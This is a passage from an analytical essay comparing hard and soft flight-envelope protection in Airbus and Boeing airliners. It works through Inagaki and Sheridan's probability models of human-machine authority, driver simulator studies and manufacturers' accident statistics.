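BEA concentrated on detecting and treating mental illness in pilots, and on reducing the loss of income that discourages them from reporting it. It did not recommend such an autopilot or a change to the cockpit door. EASA recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, but in 2016 it let them decide for themselves after assessing the risks. These measures can fail too, because a pilot can hide an illness from his employer, as the co-pilot did, but they do not stop a well-meaning crew from correcting a faulty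 machine.

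## A probability model of who should have the last word

Mistaken interventions matter for ordinary limits as well as for an autopilot that nobody aboard can switch off. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a warning, a soft limit and a hard limit, assuming that the person and the computer can both be wrong. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, built the model for car driving, but what they call hard and soft protection work much like Airbus's and Boeing's limits, respectively.

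A driver can fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, or do something dangerous, such as moving into the path of a faster car. A computer that brakes for an inattentive driver is like Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter jet up when the pilot has not. A computer that blocks a lane change is like a limit on the flight envelope, so the lane-change half of the model is the relevant half here.

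### When the computer can be wrong

The computer makes two checks. It detects that the driver is about to change lanes, for instance from repeated glances at the side mirror, and then judges whether the next lane is safe. It intervenes only if it detects the action and considers it dangerous. When a lane change really is dangerous, the chance of preventing an accident is:

- *Hard limit:* P(action detected) × P(danger recognised)
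- *Soft limit:* P(action detected) × P(danger recognised) × P(driver gives way to the heavier steering)
- *Warning:* P(action detected) × P(danger recognised) × P(driver heeds the warning)

Suppose the computer detects 98 percent of lane changes and recognises 95 percent of dangers. A hard limit then prevents 93 percent of the accidents. If 70 percent of drivers give way when the steering gets heavier, a soft limit prevents 65 percent. By this measure, a hard limit can never do worse than a soft limit or a warning, because those prevent accidents only when the driver also gives way. A soft limit beats a warning only if more drivers give way to heavier steering than to a sound.

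When the lane change is safe, the chance of a wrong intervention is the same for all three:

P(action detected) × P(safe situation judged dangerous)

But the consequences differ. A false warning is annoying. A driver who meets a false soft limit can push harder and change lanes anyway, while a false hard limit takes that option away. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, an article in Japanese on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, Inagaki (2018) gives the example of a petrol tanker that brakes suddenly just ahead. A driver who cannot stop in time may want to swerve even though another car is coming up in the next lane. If a hard limit blocks the steering, the driver hits the tanker.

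Inagaki and Sheridan doubted that engineers could easily make false alarms rare. Engineers tend to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, and no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. The computer could wait longer to collect more information before it decides. The delay barely weakens a hard limit, but it leaves a driver who gets a warning less time to respond.

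### A rule for choosing between the limits

Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas do not settle which limit is better overall, because they put no figures on the losses. Adding losses gives a simple decision rule. It is an illustration that goes beyond their model, and it uses six quantities:

- *q* is the share of mistakes among the inputs that the computer has to judge, such as hard pulls on the stick near the edge of the envelope.
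- *h* is the chance that the computer challenges a mistaken input.
- *f* is the chance that it challenges a correct one.
- *b* is the chance that a mistaken pilot gives way to a soft limit.
- *L* is the loss from a mistake that nothing stops.
- *M* is the loss from blocking a correct input.

Under a hard limit, the expected loss per input comes from mistakes that the computer misses and correct inputs that it blocks:

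q(1 − h)L + (1 − q)fM

Under a soft limit, it comes from mistakes that the computer misses and mistakes that the pilot forces through:

q(1 − h)L + qh(1 − b)L

The first term is the same in both, so a hard limit is better when:

**q·h·(1 − b)·L > (1 − q)·f·M**

Nobody has measured these quantities for airliners, so the figures below are invented to show how the rule behaves:

| Situation | q | h | b | f | A soft limit is better if M exceeds |
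|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensors | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.05 | About 560 L |
| Working sensors, pilots who give way more often | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | About 94 L |
| Working sensors, pilots who are right half the time | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.05 | About 6 L |
| Failed sensors | 0.05 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | About L/63 |

In the first row, a hard limit is worse only if blocking a correct input is more than about 560 times as bad as letting a mistake through, which is hard to imagine if the mistake can destroy the aircraft. In the last row, false data makes the computer challenge every input, and 95 percent of those inputs are correct. A hard limit is better there only if letting a mistake through is more than about 63 times as bad as blocking a correct input.

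A designer has to choose one kind of limit for both situations. If L and M are equal, the first and last rows have the same expected loss when about 23 percent of the inputs come from flights with failed sensors. Below that share, the hard limit has the lower expected loss. The case for hard limits therefore holds even if sensors sometimes fail, as long as false data causes a fairly small share of the conflicts between pilots and computers.

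L and M will often differ, and M depends heavily on height. The false pitch-down on Lufthansa 1829 happened at 31,000 feet and hurt nobody, but a false pitch-down that lost as much height on approach would destroy the aircraft.

The values also differ between limits. For the angle-of-attack limit, M is usually small when the sensors are right, because pulling past the stall gains the pilot nothing. In the last 50 feet before landing, both M and the share of correct pulls rise, as at Bilbao. For the load-factor limit, M could be the loss of the aircraft if a pilot in a steep dive needed 3.5 g to miss the ground. The rule can therefore favour a hard limit on angle of attack and a soft one on load factor in the same aircraft.

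Inagaki's article suggests a way to judge q without accident statistics, by asking whether the computer can tell what the person intends. If a driver stamps on the accelerator in a car park, a computer can reasonably infer that the driver meant to brake. Inagaki thinks a hard limit is acceptable for this kind of slip, because blocking the unintended action serves the driver's real aim. In the lane change, the computer cannot tell whether the driver failed to see the other car, saw it and judged it far enough away, or is swerving around an obstacle. Inagaki therefore considers a soft limit safer in that case, but warns that designers who choose one must accept that some mistaken drivers will crash.

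By this test, holding the stick fully back near a stall is closer to the wrong-pedal case than to the lane-change case, because a stall would defeat the pilot's aim. A hard pull at high speed is more ambiguous, because the pilot could be panicking or could have correctly judged that the ground is close.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a pilot who is right always overrides a soft limit, but some correct pilots will give way to a heavy, shaking column, just as some mistaken ones do. If c is the chance that a correct pilot gives way, the right-hand side of the rule becomes (1 − q)·f·(1 − c)·M. With c at one half, a soft limit would be better in the first row of the table only if M exceeded about 1,130 L. In the failed-sensor case, a hard limit would be better if L exceeded about 32 M instead of 63 M. Correct pilots who override too late also make soft limits less valuable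 than the simple rule suggests.

Inagaki and Sheridan pointed out that a driver who is not trying to turn may never notice a false activation of the hard limit on lane changes, because the limit only cancels the driver's steering. But an Airbus's angle-of-attack protection can lower the nose by itself, as it did on Qantas 72, and the rule would need another term for that harm.

The model also assumes that the computer's two checks fail independently. If each check is right 90 percent of the time, the computer gets both right 81 percent of the time. That figure would be 80 percent if the errors never coincided and 90 percent if they always did. The assumption matters little in a fly-by-wire aircraft, where the computers receive the pilot's input as an electrical signal and so hardly need to detect it.

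More seriously, the pilot's errors and the computer's can have the same cause. On Air France 447, blocked probes both removed the stall protection and confused the crew. If pilots make more mistakes on flights where the protection has been lost, the average value of h is higher than the share of mistakes a hard limit would catch. Suppose the protection works on 95 percent of all flights but on only 80 percent of those where a pilot pulls too hard; the correct value of h is then 0.8.

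The limit may also change how often pilots make mistakes. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) distinguishes overtrust, the mistaken belief that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, the decision to depend on it because of that belief. Inagaki thought drivers were unlikely to over-rely on automatic emergency braking because they rarely see it work, gain little by depending on it for a few seconds, and would risk their lives if it failed.

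This reassurance applies only partly to airliners. Pilots practise with the protections in simulators, so they have more chance to come to trust them, and the captain at Habsheim did gain from relying on them, because he could plan a slower flyby. With the figures in the first row, a hard limit fails to stop 5 percent of mistakes and a soft limit fails to stop 33.5 percent. Ignoring false alarms, the hard limit would lose its advantage only if relying on it made mistakes almost seven times as common.

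### Who should decide to abandon a take-off?

The lane-change model compares fixed arrangements, where either the driver or the computer always prevails. Inagaki had earlier analysed an aviation decision in which authority could pass from the pilot to the computer within seconds, and describes it in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). If an engine fails during the take-off roll, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and come back to land. The standard rule depends on V1, a speed the crew calculate beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 and continue if it has reached that speed.

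The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide, and pull back the thrust levers. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Inagaki's probability model allows for three complications:

1. The sensor can report an engine failure that has not happened.
2. The pilot can misjudge the alert, or be unable to decide whether it is true.
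3. A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the situation.

Inagaki then calculated the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded, for different ways of allocating the decision. The best choice changes as the aircraft accelerates:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
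- Between the two, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

The extra distance an aircraft needs to stop when the pilot hesitates helps to explain the change. Suppose an aircraft is travelling at 140 knots, or 72 m/s, and gaining 2 m/s every second, and its brakes can slow it by 3 m/s every second. If the pilot hesitates for one second, the aircraft covers about 73 m in that time and then needs about 49 m more to stop, because it is going faster. Near V1, that extra 120 m or so may take it off the end of the runway. At 60 knots there is plenty of runway left, and the pilot can use the extra second to check whether the alert is false.

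In the paper that gives the proof, Inagaki concludes that the decision should "neither be fully automated nor be left always to the pilot". This conflicts with Billings's principle that the human must be in command, at least if the principle applies to every moment of a flight. Inagaki's broader objection draws on the engineer William Rouse's observation that people who most need a machine's help are likely to have the least attention to spare for managing it. An arrangement that waits for the pilot's permission can therefore fail when the pilot most needs help.

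The proof shows that no fixed allocation of authority is best under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show that a real computer could judge engine failures well enough to be given authority near V1. Moving authority between pilot and computer also creates a hazard, because the pilot may not know which of them has it. The Asiana crew at San Francisco lost track of a mode change much simpler than such a transfer. Inagaki acknowledged that automation can surprise its users if it behaves differently in different situations, particularly when two situations look almost the same.

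A less drastic option is to leave the decision with the pilot but change the display. When a message says that an engine has failed, the pilot has to translate it into "stop" before V1 or "go" afterwards, and can get this wrong. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional one. But according to Inagaki, another experiment by the same three researchers found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

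A "Go" or "Abort" message already shifts some practical authority. The pilot can reject the advice, but most pilots with only a second or two to act would probably follow it. Designers also influence the decision by withholding information. On some aircraft, the engine fire bell stays silent after V1 until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed, which removes one reason to attempt a stop that is no longer safe.

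Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, suggests reconciling automatic action with human authority by having operators approve certain life-saving actions in advance. The machine could then carry them out without a new command. Inagaki's example is retracting the speed brakes at Cali.

Advance approval by pilots would address Pritchett's point that people can delegate authority and take it back, but only if the pilots are free to refuse. A fighter pilot who can switch off Auto GCAS but leaves it on has plausibly consented to its automatic recoveries. An airline pilot assigned to an A320 has not made the same choice, because refusing would mean flying a different aircraft or finding another job.

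### Helping people and forbidding them

People may judge a machine that acts for them differently from one that stops them. In Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, ten students drove a simulator on a two-lane expressway at about 80 km/h while answering an arithmetic question every three seconds to keep them distracted. In one scenario, roadworks closed their lane just as a faster car approached in the blind spot. In another, a car cut in ahead of them and braked hard. The students drove without help, with a spoken warning, and with automatic action, which either cancelled their steering or braked for them. Each scenario contained two hazards, so there were 20 encounters under each condition:

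| Scenario | Collisions without help | With a warning | With automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change into a faster car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The students rated the warning and the steering block as about equally effective, but found the block significantly less acceptable. Their ratings of automatic braking did not differ significantly from those of the warning on either measure. Inagaki and Sheridan report the same pattern from simulator experiments. They conjectured that people can accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

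The collision figures are weaker evidence for the model's ranking of the limits. The model implies that a hard limit should prevent at least as many accidents as a warning, yet there were slightly more collisions with the steering block than with the warning. The difference is too small to mean much, but it does not confirm the prediction. Every student also drove without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with either system. With only ten students, the study could also have missed a real difference in how they rated braking.

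Later results on acceptance were mixed. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared all three types of support in a simulator. The hard limit prevented more collisions than the soft one, as the model predicts, and drivers found it as acceptable as the soft limit and the warning. So dislike of hard limits may depend on how the system behaves. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) had found that drivers accepted automatic intervention as long as it could not surprise them. Inagaki proposed, as one remedy, that the machine announce what it is about to do as it acts.

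People like soft limits partly because they can override them, even when the machine is right. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) found in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that soft limits helped drivers avoid accidents but could be less effective when a driver reasoned wrongly under uncertainty. Such drivers lower b in the decision rule.

Inagaki and Sheridan report that the simulated computer in the acceptance experiments never misjudged the traffic or the driver. The drivers were therefore rating hard limits that had never blocked a correct manoeuvre, and they would probably have rated them lower after a few false activations.

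Drivers are also an imperfect guide to pilots. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, warns against treating a highly trained airline pilot like a driver who may have had no instruction since passing a test. Pilots often have more time to respond, too. They have five seconds to respond to a TCAS command, while a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact. Better training and more time should make pilots right more often and more willing to yield when a limit is right. Both effects favour soft limits, although the Colgan captain pulled against the stick pusher despite his training.

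Acceptance matters differently in an airliner than in a car, because a driver who dislikes a system may switch it off or buy another car, while an Airbus pilot cannot easily remove the limits. But airlines and pilots can decline to use the limits fully, as US airlines did when they left out the full-back-stick escape.

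## What the accident rates show about the two designs

Nobody has measured how often a limit blocks a correct input, but both manufacturers publish accident rates every year. People often confuse two questions when they cite these rates. One is whether envelope protection of any kind makes flying safer, which requires comparing aircraft that have it with aircraft that don't. The other is whether hard limits are safer than soft ones, which requires comparing two groups of aircraft that both have protection.

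### Fly-by-wire aircraft and their predecessors

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958*, whose latest edition appeared in February 2026, sorts airliners into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, from 1988, adds fly-by-wire and envelope protection. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 percent lower for the fourth generation than for the third. By the end of 2025, fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights.

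The fourth generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787, Airbus's fly-by-wire models and Embraer's E-Jets. The 737NG and its successor, the MAX, count as third generation. The 91 percent figure can therefore help show whether protection improves safety, but it can't show that Airbus's limits are better than Boeing's, because the fourth generation includes both.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, the fourth generation had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade. The third averaged 0.06 per million flights. If accidents happen independently at a rate r per flight, the chance of seeing none in n flights is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after n flights without an accident is:

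upper bound ≈ 3/n

If about half of the 293 million flights, or 150 million, took place in the last decade, the upper bound is 0.02 accidents per million flights, one-third of the rate for the third generation. At the third generation's rate, those flights would have produced about nine accidents on average, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 8,000.

But something besides envelope protection is also making fourth-generation flights safer. Over the last decade, the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents of all kinds per million flights and the fourth had 0.04. Loss of control accounts for 0.06 of the 0.10 difference. The rest comes from other kinds of accident, and limits on angle of attack or bank would do little to prevent most of them.

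The fatal accident rate for runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway, is 60 percent lower in the fourth generation. This gives a rough estimate of how much of the 91 percent fall in loss-of-control accidents came from better airlines, newer aircraft and other general advantages. If those advantages also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60 percent, envelope protection would have to account only for the further fall from 40 percent of the old rate to 9 percent, which is still a large reduction of about 78 percent. The estimate may give the general advantages too much credit, because Airbus attributes some of the runway improvement to new technology in the same aircraft.

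### Boeing's rates for each type

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists accident rates by aircraft type over each type's whole service life. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it too damaged to be worth repairing. The last column below is an addition to Boeing's figures. It gives the 95 percent interval from a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events:

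| Type | Limits | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family, before the neo | Hard | 14 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| A320neo family | Hard | 1 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| A330 | Hard | 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| A350 | Hard | 1 | 0.46 | 0.01 to 2.6 |
| 777 | Soft | 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| 787 | Soft | 0 | 0.00 | Boeing gives no departures |
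| 737NG | Conventional controls | 11 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| 737 MAX | Conventional controls | 2 | 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

The A350 has the highest rate in the table because of a single accident in about 2.2 million departures. If the MAX's rate of 0.27 proved that its design is dangerous, the A350's design would have to be even more dangerous. The case against the MAX rests on what investigators found about MCAS, and it would be just as strong if the MAX's rate were lower.

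The A320 and 737NG are the best-matched pair for testing whether protection helps, since they compete for the same routes. Their accident rates are almost the same, which seems to contradict Airbus's figure. But with only 25 accidents to compare, the A320's true rate could be anywhere from less than half to about twice the 737NG's. According to Airbus, loss of control caused about a third of fatal accidents over the last 20 years, so even a system that prevented every such accident would cut the total by only about a third, which is too small an effect to detect with so few accidents. The A320 also entered service about ten years before the 737NG, when flying was more dangerous.

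Accident rates can fall sharply without envelope protection. The Boeing 737-300, -400 and -500, which date from the 1980s, have had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures. The rate for the 737NG, which also has conventional controls, is 70 percent lower. Airbus counts both groups as third-generation aircraft, so the 91 percent figure compares the fourth generation with a group that includes many older aircraft with higher accident rates.

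### The 777 against the A330

The 777 and the A330, long-haul airliners that both entered service in the mid-1990s, are the closest match for comparing soft limits with hard ones. Each has had two fatal hull losses at a rate of 0.12 per million departures, which implies about 16.7 million departures.

Two accidents on each side are too few to show that the designs are equally safe. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the accident rates runs from about 1/14 to 14, so either type could be several times safer than the other. If two equally safe types had the same number of departures, a split of five accidents to none would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. It would take a split of six to none to pass the usual 5 percent test.

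The number of departures each type needs, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates r₁ and r₂, is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂)/(r₁ − r₂)²

If one type's accident rate were 0.12 per million flights and the other's were half that, each type would need about 390 million flights for the difference to be detected reliably. The 777 would take roughly 700 years to fly that many at its average pace since it entered service. Adding the A320 family to the Airbus side would help little, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the smaller Boeing fleet, and the comparison would then be between short-haul and long-haul flying.

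The totals also include accidents in which the choice of limit made little difference, such as Air France 447 and Asiana 214.

Counting only loss-of-control accidents would be fairer, but neither type has had a fatal one in the last decade. Even if all 16.7 million of the 777's departures had fallen in that decade, the upper bound on its rate would be 3/16.7, or 0.18 per million. That is three times the third generation's actual rate, so the 777's lack of such accidents can't by itself show that soft limits help at all. The fourth generation's record is convincing because it pools many types, and Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of its flights in 2025. The statistical evidence for envelope protection is therefore mostly evidence about hard limits. Soft limits have been used on far fewer flights, so the weaker evidence for them doesn't mean they work less well.

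### Other differences between the fleets

Neither manufacturer adjusts its rates for who flies the aircraft, where or when. Several differences could distort the comparisons:

- *Airline and region.* From 2016 to 2025, airlines based in Western and Central Africa had 11.63 hull losses per million departures, according to Boeing, against 0.19 for those in North and Central America and the Caribbean. A type that sells well in a riskier region will look more dangerous than it is.
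- *Period and aircraft age.* The worldwide fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before. A type that did most of its flying earlier has a worse lifetime rate for that reason alone. Older aircraft may also pass to airlines with less money for maintenance and training.
- *Route length.* Landing takes up about 1 percent of a typical short flight but accounts for 35 percent of fatal accidents, so it makes sense to count departures instead of hours. But a long flight gives sensors more time to fail in cruise. If 777 flights were 40 percent longer than A330 flights, equal rates per departure would mean a rate per hour about 29 percent lower for the 777.
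- *Training.* Airlines changed how they teach stall recovery after Air France 447, and crews of every type benefited. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with a notable part of the long-term improvement.
- *Terrain warnings.* The share of flights with modern navigation computers and terrain warnings rose from 68 to 99 percent in 20 years, while the rate of fatal crashes into terrain by aircraft under control fell by 94 percent. This affects comparisons of all accidents much more than comparisons of loss of control.

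These factors would have to produce an elevenfold difference on their own to account for the 91 percent figure. The gap between regions is larger than that, but the most dangerous region had only about half a million departures in ten years, too few to dominate a worldwide average. The factors more likely exaggerate a real benefit. They are a bigger problem for the comparison of hard and soft limits, where nobody knows even which kind is safer.

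### What the manufacturers leave out

Both companies have an interest in the result. Airbus groups aircraft by generation, which puts its own current models in the safest group and its main competitor, the 737, in the one below. The generations do differ technically, but the grouping is also good advertising for Airbus. Boeing does not group aircraft by control system, so its summary contains no estimate of the effect of its soft limits.

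When accidents are this rare, rules about what to count can change the ranking. In June 2025 an Air India 787 crashed shortly after take-off, killing 260 people. Both manufacturers leave the crash out of their figures because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Britain's transport ministry was still awaiting the final report in June 2026, according to its *Air India Flight AI-171 anniversary statement* (DfT, 2026). If the 787 has made about 5 million flights, counting this accident would raise its rate from zero to 0.2 per million, above the 777's. Even without the accident, the upper bound on the 787's rate would be 3/5, or 0.6 per million.

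Boeing also excludes missing aircraft, including Malaysia Airlines 370, a 777 that vanished in 2014. Airbus excludes acceptance and test flights, so it leaves out the A320 that stalled near Perpignan.

The definition of loss of control matters most for judging automation. Airbus does not count an accident in this category if a system failure was the main cause, but the two can be hard to separate. The regional tables in Boeing's summary put Lion Air 610 under loss of control and Ethiopian 302 under system failure, although MCAS acted on false data in both. If an envelope protection with a faulty sensor flew an aircraft into the ground, the accident might also count as a system failure. The loss-of-control rate would then reflect the stalls that protection prevents but not the crashes it causes. The false pitch-downs on Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 killed nobody, so this has probably not distorted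 the rate much so far.

### What outside bodies concluded

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of the US government and the aviation industry, studied loss-of-control accidents. Its *Implementation Plan for Flight Envelope Protection in New Airplane Designs* (2003) called envelope protection the most effective way to prevent such accidents. The plan asked that new designs protect against excessive angle of attack or low speed, uneven thrust and excessive bank, "using hard or soft limits".

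CAST expected the benefit to arrive slowly because airlines keep aircraft for decades. On its own scoring scale, it rated the measure at 0 by 2007, 4.2 by 2020 and 21 once every aircraft had it. In its plan, CAST also noted that fly-by-wire protection did not exist for turboprops, and asked their manufacturers to come as close to it as they could.

According to SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022), Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier agreed to include envelope protection in future designs. CAST later closed another action on bank protection because manufacturers had already met its aim.

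This is good evidence that specialists thought protection worked, but weak evidence that the two kinds work equally well, because the plan doesn't compare them. CAST also needs manufacturers to cooperate voluntarily, which gives it a practical reason not to tell one of them that its design is wrong. Its list leaves out a limit on load factor, the hard limit with the weakest safety case.

Xu Wei, a human factors researcher at Zhejiang University, writes in *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021) that the dispute over hard and soft limits has gone on for years without a conclusion. Both makers' accident rates are extremely low, and there are too few accidents for a full scientific comparison.

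Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use Airbus and Boeing as one of three case studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They infer that different design philosophies carry different risks and are "not necessarily inherently better or worse". In their view, a company should apply its philosophy consistently and explain any departure from it to users.

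Nobody has shown that either philosophy is inherently better, but that doesn't establish that the two are equally safe. Kahn and colleagues give no accident rates. They cite the popularity and good safety record of both makers' aircraft as proof that both approaches work, but those aircraft also benefit from other improvements in aviation safety. Their main examples, the MAX accidents and Air France 447, don't test either philosophy in operation. The MAX has conventional controls, and MCAS was not a soft limit, while the Air France A330 had already lost its hard limit on angle of attack.

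The MAX is also an odd example of automation bias, because its pilots were trying to counteract the automation. Asiana 214 would have been a better example. Lion Air 610 gives some support to the advice to explain departures from a design philosophy, but Ethiopian 302 crashed after Boeing had explained MCAS.

Kahn and colleagues have better support for their conclusion that keeping a "human-in-the-loop" is not enough to prevent accidents, because a few clear counterexamples, such as Colgan 3407, can establish it without accident rates.
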